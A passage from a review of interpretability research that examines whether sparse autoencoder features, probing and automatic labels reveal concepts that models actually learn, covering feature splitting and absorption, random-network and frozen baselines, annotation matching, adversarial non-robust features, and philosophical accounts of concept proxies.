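Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used existing SAEs for all 32 layers, with 32,768 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The researchers reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. When they strengthened it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

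A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When the researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it wrote about a coffin. When they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. By Freiesleben's two conditions, this feature represents the letters "coff", since it is active on them and suppressing it keeps them out of the output. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", which may be why the automatic label covered only coffee. A feature with a label about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and one with a label about climate change was active on 97% of tokens.

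Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose a list of ten terms for each label, but after rescaling, the intended feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. A feature labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

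Steering, or changing a feature's activation to influence the output, was fragile. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model did not choose tennis until the strength reached 2. A feature about coffee and health made the model choose coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6. At 8, the grammar began to break down.

These examples show that users cannot tell from a label whether a feature will behave as expected. They can't be used to estimate how often features fail, because Ronge and colleagues picked them and each steering result they show is one short continuation.

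### Splitting and absorption

The number of features that seem to match a concept can depend on the size of the SAE. Anthropic found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with 1 million features, two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each of the eleven may be sensible, but the count depends as much on the researchers' choice of SAE as on how the model represents San Francisco.

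Absorption is a problem for anyone who relies on a broad feature, because the feature is unexpectedly inactive on some examples of its concept, as the "pet" feature is on dogs. In one Top-K SAE, Zhang and colleagues found a feature for tokens that start with *s*, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It missed 682 such tokens, and on 306 of them, including "stasis", a feature for "st" was active instead. Someone who saw that the *s* feature was inactive on "stasis" would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

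Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption happens where two concepts overlap, with the SAE using the more specific one for the shared cases. Researchers usually describe the broader concept as containing the narrower one, but the letter study suggests that it need not. Only 56% of the tokens that activated the "st" feature started with *s*, and the others included "isStatic" and "RestController". Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, none of which lay inside the letter's main feature.

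### Disagreement between training runs

If features belong to the model and not just to the SAE, separate SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Other studies found that each SAE's features, taken together, still spanned a similar space, and that the features that varied between runs contributed little to reconstructing the model's activations.

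Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted two features as a match if the encoder and the decoder both paired them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The table shows the share of features that matched. BatchTopK is a variant of Top-K that limits the average number of active features over a batch of inputs.

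| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens. Very different sets of features can serve the same purpose, as with the two descriptions of the bank's loan applicant.

The 0.7 threshold is strict, and a looser one would produce more matches. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK features. But features matched under a looser threshold can have different meanings. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature's automatic label described medical topics, and the other's described mathematical expressions and code.

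### The case for stable features

Peng and colleagues argue that much of this instability comes from SAEs that are too small or too sparse. They assume that a model represents each text as a sum of a few "atomic" features from a long, fixed list. They prove that if the texts contain enough combinations of these features, the list is essentially unique. No other list can describe every text exactly with fewer features per text, and any shorter list needs at least twice as many features for some texts. They also prove that as SAEs grow, they recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common, provided that the sparsity is right.

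Researchers can test this theory's predictions. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70% of the feature directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

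The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting will come back in larger SAEs. If an SAE has room for only one feature about pets, it learns a general one. With room for two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words starting with *a*. The broad feature became less accurate as the SAEs grew, then recovered. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that excessive sparsity caused the splitting. Larger SAEs also matched known categories of places and species better.

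These results are more encouraging than those of Ghosh and colleagues, but the two studies don't contradict each other. For the figures above, Peng and colleagues counted two features as the same if their decoder directions were similar. Ghosh and colleagues also required the encoder to agree, and deliberately reduced the training data. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, 60% to 66% of the features in the SAE with 4,096 features still had a match in every larger SAE. But they studied only embedding models, so it is unclear whether their findings apply to the internal layers of models that write text.

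A stable feature may still not match a human concept. For example, many of the SAEs for Gemma had a feature for "this letter near the start", which is not a category people normally use. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that people and AI models may arrive at shared concepts because both describe the world with a few concepts at a time.

### Changing the unit of analysis

Other researchers doubt that a single direction is the right unit to label. In *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions into blocks. One of their ordinary SAE features is active on a rabbit's face. The corresponding block has several coordinates, and different positions within it represent the nose and the eyes. Two of their three designs keep only the blocks with the largest overall activation for each input, so the model uses few concepts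 at a time but can represent each one in detail.

Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary Top-K SAE. This result is unsurprising because the data were designed to suit the blocks, but it does show how an ordinary SAE can break one concept into fragments. In DINOv3, a model trained on images, the concepts the researchers recovered typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, they found that neurons known for detecting curves all read from one continuous representation of curves. A label such as "curve" would therefore describe the whole block, and someone would still have to work out what each position in it means.

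A feature may also correspond to an operation rather than a topic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish "value-like" features, which are tied to particular information, from "pointer-like" features, which help with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the text. They looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B by selecting features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. Removing nine such features from a Top-K SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

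These features mattered, but their effects on the output varied. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features they selected (some counted more than once because they served several tasks) had roughly the same effect every time. A copying feature's effect should vary, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different words. A topic label would therefore be wrong for such a feature, even if its strongest examples were all about fruit.

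Consistent effects were even rarer among value-like features, which the researchers selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. In the ReLU SAE, only 5 of the 7,715 features with enough data had a consistent effect. This may help explain why steering was so fragile in Llama. But features with inconsistent effects could still match concepts, because a concept can affect the output differently in different contexts. A feature for France could reasonably make "Paris" more likely in one sentence and "French" in another.

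## Which tests tell a meaningful feature from a meaningless one?

A good test score is evidence that a feature is meaningful only if a meaningless feature would usually score lower. Bau and colleagues made this comparison when they randomly rotated a layer's axes and counted how many concepts still matched an axis. Many tests of learned features make no such comparison, or use a baseline that is too easy to beat.

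### Can people see a pattern?

The simplest tests check whether the examples that activate a feature have something visible in common. Chang and colleagues introduced a well-known one in 2009 for topic models, which group the words in a collection of documents into topics. A participant sees several words from one topic and one from elsewhere, such as "violin, flute, cement, drum, piano", and tries to pick the intruder. If the topic is an arbitrary group of words, the participant can only guess.

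*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted this test to SAEs for language models. Each question shows five short passages. Four activate the feature and have the active words highlighted. The fifth does not activate it and has random words highlighted. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so the test also covers weak activations, which labels based on the strongest examples leave out.

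Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Different judges mostly agreed on which features were easy. Two people's scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87, although each person answered only three to five questions per feature. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores also correlated with the human scores at 0.84, but a small Llama model was right only 27% of the time.

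Researchers have to decide what score counts as a pass. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, used a similar test with a pass mark of 50%. Even with 24 questions, the fewest for any feature, someone who guessed would reach that mark less than once in 1,000 attempts. The paper's software also records whether each score is significantly better than chance, a looser criterion that 61 of 141 features met. With 42 questions, the typical number, 14 correct answers would be enough to meet it, so a feature could pass even if the judge missed the intruder two-thirds of the time.

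A high score on an intruder test shows that the examples share a pattern, but not which one. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) includes a question in which the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who notices the bird and someone who notices the coat will both answer correctly, but they may disagree about what the feature represents.

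Naming tests can reveal disagreements about what a feature means. De Santis and colleagues gave 72 people 18 questions each about concepts that two image models had learned without labels. Participants picked out images that didn't belong, chose an image to complete a set, and named concepts in one or two words. Their accuracy was up to 25% higher at finding the odd image and up to 64% higher at completing sets with the researchers' own model than with an earlier one. They also gave its concepts more similar names.

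The study compared two trained models, so it shows which model's concepts are easier to recognise but not how well people would do with random ones. Agreement on a name is also weak evidence about recall, since people see only images that activate the concept.

Ratings are weaker evidence because people don't have to use the concept to answer a question. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable features of image networks were. SAE features scored much higher than the networks' ordinary channels. For early-layer features that had averaged 2.5 or less, highlighting the pixels responsible for each activation raised ratings by about half a point. But features picked for their low ratings tend to score higher with a second group of raters anyway, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

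Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also devised an automatic measure of whether a feature responds to similar things in different images. It subtracts the score of an artificial concept that highlights random parts of each image. Their SAE features scored 0.37 on this measure, and the ordinary channels scored 0.09.

In *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), 21 volunteers judged names that the language model GPT-4o had written for units of an image network. They agreed in 78% of cases that the name described a pattern in the unit's example images, but in only 61% that it fitted the highlighted area of the image being explained. The second judgement matters more to someone who wants to understand the network's prediction for that image.

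The study reports no comparison with random units, which might also have done fairly well. GPT-4o found "circular holes or openings" in both cassette tapes and birdhouses, and matched this concept to a lizard's round eye. In another example, it named a unit after parallel wooden sticks and matched the concept to French fries. If names can be this general, one will seem to fit almost any set of pictures.

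### Features of a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores for automatic labels show that a network has learned something.

Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which cannot produce sensible text. A larger language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words had activated that feature. In many settings, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was larger for the smallest models.

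A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why. They replaced a trained model's input for each word with a new random vector every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights, by contrast, still receives the same input each time "coffee" appears, so the word can still be identified from its activations. An SAE can then learn a feature for that word, and the label "the word coffee" will be correct.

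Such a feature's meaning comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues looked for more abstract features by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. But a wide spread alone is not a sign of meaning, because the control's features also had a consistently wide spread, and their labels were nearly useless.

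Heap and colleagues suggest that text may be unusually easy for random networks because most words and topics are rare, and a random network may preserve this sparse structure well enough for an SAE to find it. In chess, however, an earlier study found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on the positions of several pieces, so a feature for a single move would not capture it.

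### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations. They made these from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct sparsity, then looked for the SAE direction most similar to each known one.

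They tested TopK, BatchTopK and two other designs. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka learns a series of nested dictionaries. They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²),

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and *x̄* is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

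When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many wrong combinations can evidently approximate the same activations.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 examples and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. Because the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all activity at these frequencies, an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

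Meaningless directions would fail this test, because even the closest of 3,200 random directions to a known feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.35 with it. But success in an artificial setting may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues assumed that features occur independently, whereas related topics such as hospitals and doctors tend to appear together. TopK also did best on another artificial benchmark, which included related features, but on a real language model it had no clear advantage over partly random versions of itself.

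### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values and trained the rest:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position.
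- **Frozen Encoder:** random weights determine how strongly each feature responds to an input, while training adjusts the activation threshold and the decoder.

The researchers compared the SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o mini labelled a feature, and another used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Half the passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. For probing, they chose the feature that best distinguished a concept, such as positive reviews, and trained a simple classifier on it. For editing, they trained a mask to select features and copied those features' values from one word to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

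In the headline results, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows results for BatchTopK in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
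|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines also differ in how random their features are. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, so its features can be active on sensible sets of passages even though their directions are random. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when features are active, so the Frozen Decoder's good scores do not show that features with meaningless activity can pass them.

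The Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn even more. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any of its 73,728 directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out full alignment but not partial alignment. If *r* is a feature's random starting direction and *f* is a true direction perpendicular to it, training can move the feature to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* without exceeding the limit. The feature then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *f*, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter version with a limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of up to 0.31 with *f*. It scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

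The Frozen Encoder comes closest to a set of meaningless features, and interpretability scores distinguished it from a trained SAE. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's features averaged 0.90.

Even these features may pick up something real, because a model's activations are not random. Suppose the activations for striped animals fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (4, 0), and those for plain animals fill a disc of the same size centred on (−4, 0). If a feature has a random direction and is active when an activation's strength along it is above zero, there is about a 42% chance that it will be active on exactly the striped animals, and a 42% chance that it will be active on exactly the plain ones. In a real model with many dimensions, any one direction is less likely to separate a given concept, but an SAE with 73,728 features has many chances to include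 one that does.

A random feature can match a human concept. The baselines show that a good score is weak evidence that the model learned the feature in training or uses it. They also show how much of a score comes from other sources. In probing, for example, researchers pick the best of tens of thousands of features, so some will fit by luck.

Fully trained SAEs still did better in most comparisons. Across three layers in two language models, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Another weakness of the editing test is that its score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. In two of the three layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which left little room for differences.

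Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test separately.

### Matching groups of features to annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features directly with human labels. They trained SAEs on embeddings from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used the bird attributes in CUB and the object labels in COCO as concepts. Since an SAE can split one concept among several features, they allowed up to three features to match a concept together.

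Their algorithm first records whether each feature is active on each image, ignoring how strongly. It then builds a group in steps:

1. Find the feature that best matches the positive examples not yet covered.
2. Add it to the group, which counts as active when any of its members is.
3. Remove the examples it covers and repeat, stopping when another feature would no longer improve the group's F1 score.

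In step 1, the recommended measure is F₀.₅, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall).

Precision matters more here because other features can fill in missing examples, but nothing can remove a false alarm from the group.

Suppose images 1 to 4 of eight are striped. Images 1 and 2 show zebras, and 3 and 4 show striped shirts.

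| Feature | Active on images | F1 alone | F₀.₅, first round | F₀.₅, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 to 7 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

If only one feature could match "striped", C would have the highest F1, although it is active on almost every image. The algorithm instead chooses A in the first round, which leaves images 3 and 4 unmatched. In the second round it chooses B. Together, A and B are active on images 1 to 5, with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Adding C would lower the F1 to 0.73, so the algorithm stops.

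A larger dictionary makes chance matches more likely. Suppose a random feature has a 50% chance of being active on each of eight images, independently of the others. It has a 1 in 256 chance of matching a given set of labels exactly. A dictionary of 128 such features will probably contain no exact match, whereas one of 4,096 will contain about 16. Real datasets have far more images, so exact matches by chance are very unlikely, but partial matches still become more common as the dictionary grows. Klotz and colleagues found that the scores of an untrained SAE rose steadily with its size, so they subtract the untrained score when they compare dictionaries.

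After the subtraction, groups of features matched the concepts better than single features did. But on the birds, all the SAEs still scored well below simple classifiers trained on the original embeddings. Much of the information about the attributes was in the embeddings but not isolated in a few features.

### Changing exactly one attribute

A feature may match a concept well only because it responds to something that often appears with the concept. In one SAE, the feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball and no ball label. A tennis feature would match "sports ball" fairly well in a dataset where most balls appear in tennis scenes.

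To separate such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In one pair, a bird's belly changes from solid to striped while its pose and background stay the same. In another, an umbrella disappears from a street scene. The final sets contained 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 object pairs. People checked every object pair in the final set, but for the birds they checked only the pairs that a classifier had flagged and a sample of the rest. They rejected about 10% of that sample, so some faulty edits probably remain.

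The researchers checked whether the group matched to an added attribute became active and whether the group matched to a removed one became inactive. Suppose that in 100 pairs of birds, a striped belly replaces a solid one. The "striped belly" group switches on 60 times and off 10 times, an average change of +0.5, while the "solid belly" group switches on 10 times and off 40 times, an average change of −0.3. Their TAPAScore is the first average minus the second, or 0.8. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the objects, because the researchers only removed objects.

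This test is closer to the knob game of Marconato and colleagues than most, because the researchers change the picture and watch the features. It does not show whether the model uses those features to make predictions.

### Which scores separated trained from untrained SAEs

Klotz and colleagues compared five kinds of score on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The matching score fell clearly without training, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were less reliable:

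- A score for how similar a feature's activating images are to one another barely changed.
- A score for how well a predictor can relate features to attributes separated the conditions on COCO but not on the birds.
- A score for how well an SAE preserves the neighbours of each embedding was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two, because their designers did not intend an average over all features to measure a whole SAE's quality. The third concerns the structure of the embeddings, so it is not direct evidence about human concepts.

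An untrained SAE is also an easier baseline to beat than a partly frozen one, because all its parts are random, while a partly frozen SAE can adapt its unfrozen parts to the model. Klotz and colleagues did not test partly frozen SAEs, so we don't know whether TAPAScore would distinguish a trained SAE from a Soft-Frozen Decoder. It might not, because TAPAScore measures only when features are active, and a Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn that.

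For TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. The scores may have diverged because larger dictionaries contain more features for particular species. Such a feature can match "striped breast" across the dataset, yet stay inactive when someone adds stripes to a bird of another species.

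Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size depended on the SAE design and the image model. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had their highest TAPAScores at the largest sizes on DINOv2 embeddings of birds. A high matching score did not reliably indicate a high TAPAScore. Across SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on the birds but nearly uncorrelated on COCO when groups of features could match a concept.

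A group of features can also respond to the right change and still have the wrong label. The features matched to "orange upper parts" were most active on birds with orange plumage, but several of those birds had it on their undersides. Turning a plain bird's back orange would also activate a general "orange" feature, which would seem to confirm the narrower label. Detecting the mistake would require turning the bird's underside orange instead and checking whether the group stays inactive.

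In a broader check of this kind, the researchers measured how often groups switched on or off when their own attribute had not changed. The average was 21% for birds and 12% for objects, which they consider low. But if a bird had 40 unchanged attributes, about eight of the groups for those attributes would switch. Random switching in both directions mostly cancels out in TAPAScore, so it should not inflate the score. It does limit what a user can conclude from one feature's response to one image.

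### Comparing the tests

| Test | What a good score shows | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the intruder | A feature's examples share a visible pattern | Patterns that people would name differently; weak patterns, if the pass mark is low |
| Naming or rating | People find a description plausible | Names general enough to fit almost anything |
| Scoring automatic labels | A label predicts activity in a test sample | Single-word features of random networks; labels that fail outside a balanced sample |
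| Reconstruction | The features together preserve the activations | Wrong directions that combine well; SAEs that miss rare features |
| Recovering planted features | An SAE design can find the right features in artificial data | Designs that lose their advantage on real models |
| Probing | At least one feature carries information about a concept | Lucky fits among thousands of features |
| Editing | Selected features can change one fact and spare others | Useful combinations of random directions; edits that do nothing, which score about 0.5 |
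| Matching annotations | Features are active on much the same examples as a concept | Features for things that accompany the concept; chance matches in large dictionaries |
| Changing one attribute | Features respond when the concept appears or disappears | Features for a broader concept; responses to flaws in the edited image |

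## What if a model's features are useful but match no human concept?

A feature can track a real pattern that people have no word for. It would fail any test that compares features with labelled concepts, just as a random feature would. But unlike a random feature, which researchers can safely ignore, it may be part of the reason the model works.

If a feature helps to predict the answer in cases not used in training, it carries information about something, even if nobody can say what. But this doesn't show that the pattern matters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs, traces of JPEG compression predicted the species only when the test images also contained them. A feature should therefore also stay useful on data from a different source.

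Some patterns without a name are easy to describe. For example, the SAE features that responded to a letter near the start of a token matched no everyday category, but a short phrase roughly describes them. Patterns that people can't perceive at all are harder to explain.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The best evidence for such features comes from adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these examples, which researchers had tended to treat as aberrations, exploit features that are predictive but easily disturbed.

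Suppose the correct answer *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and *f*(*x*) is a feature of the image *x*, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. For example, suppose two features both have an average of 0.8, but small changes to the images can shift the first by only 0.1 and the second by 1.5. The first feature is robust because its average stays at 0.7 or more. The second is useful but not robust because its average can fall to −0.7, which means it then tends to indicate the wrong animal.

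To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the image as a cat. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat".
4. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the results.
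5. They tested the new network on ordinary images with the correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to people, but the network trained on it learned to classify ordinary images. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
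| Altered images, new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. If the rule relabels every dog as a cat, a network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats, and would then misclassify ordinary dogs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the network learned a good deal from the invisible changes even though the visible content was misleading.

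Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building images that mainly kept the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was fairly accurate and much more resistant to such changes.

Different networks seem to learn similar patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues used a network called ResNet-50 to make the altered images, then trained five kinds of network on them. The kinds that learned best from these images were also the kinds that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

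"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) concludes that as long as models rely on useful features that match no human concept, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation method that favours recognisable shapes would hide part of what determined the prediction. The paper argues that making models interpretable will require building human assumptions into training.

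Ilyas and colleagues also noted that some adversarial examples do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. An adversarial example alone therefore does not show that a network has found a real pattern.

Researchers also disagree about how foreign these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to visible features. Others respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible features, and these may be more interpretable than they appear. For instance, a faint texture that occurs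 only along the edges of cats' ears could be described by referring to the ears.

People may miss these patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further question of whether people would use the patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. If so, people lack a word for the pattern because of a gap in their knowledge, but if not, the pattern may be useful for little beyond sorting a particular set of photographs.

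### Parts that do a concept's work

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) offers a way to describe such features without claiming that networks have concepts. On the modest account Boge adopts, a concept is stable but open to revision, and its owner can combine it with other concepts. For example, the parrot Alex could say whether two unfamiliar objects had the same colour or the same shape. This suggests that he had concepts of colour and shape, since he could apply each one separately to new objects.

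A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks. It is only a proxy because it fails to play that role in some task outside the set. The requirement of a shared causal role resembles Freiesleben's functional condition.

Boge illustrates this with a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units associated with trees, the pictures contained fewer trees, so those units performed some of the functions of the concept "tree". But other units in such networks added greyish-violet smudges to scenes, and switching them off improved the pictures. Boge argues that someone with a concept of a bed would not learn to connect beds with smudges, so the network had probably learned correlations between pixels instead.

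The definition is broad. Boge accepts that a linear regression with a column for socio-economic status presumably has a proxy for that concept, but only because somebody put it there. He finds deep networks distinctive because they develop proxies themselves.

His clearest example is SciNet, a network trained to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. It had to pass all its information through three units. One came to track the pendulum's damping constant and another its spring constant, though the network was given neither, and the third was barely active.

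In particle physics, another team reweighted simulated data to remove the information about a particle's mass, and a network that had to detect the particle then did no better than guessing. To get the same result in a second simulation, the team also had to remove information about the angles at which other particles scattered. These results show that the network needed the information, but not that any particular part of the network represented mass. SciNet is better evidence of a proxy because researchers could identify the unit that acted as one.

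Researchers could recognise SciNet's units only because they already knew which constants to plot them against. Boge worries mainly about cases where nobody has that knowledge. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer, and researchers use his name for models that succeed by exploiting accidental clues. In the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, a model succeeds through features that hold across large datasets and are valuable for science, but researchers cannot recognise them because they lack the concepts. They can then predict more than they understand. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that the AI system AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure without directly increasing understanding of how structure relates to sequence.

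Boge's definition allows such a feature to be called a proxy, because a network's proxies may also succeed at tasks where no human concept does. This may seem odd, since nobody has the concept that the feature would be a proxy for. He admits that others might prefer to say that networks have alien concepts, but considers this a stretch, since tiny changes to an image can make a network fail. The choice of term matters little to someone trying to read an explanation, because they have no word for the feature either way.

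### Does the feature represent anything?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns that much interpretability work assumes a richer form of representation than anyone has established. He contrasts linear regression, in which nearly every variable stands for something in the system under study, with a lattice gas, a simplified model of fluids that divides time into steps and space into a grid. The lattice gas reproduces large-scale flows, but anyone who took each part of it to describe a real fluid would reach false conclusions.

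Duede argues that we have no good reason to think deep networks are more like the regression than the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but that doesn't mean the units in between do. He therefore distinguishes model-directed interpretation, which asks how a network reaches its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which treats its inner workings as evidence about the world. Researchers can slip from one to the other without noticing. In one of his examples, a team studied a network that predicts a property of materials. They found that activity in an early layer grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that the team had assumed from the start that the layers represent such things.

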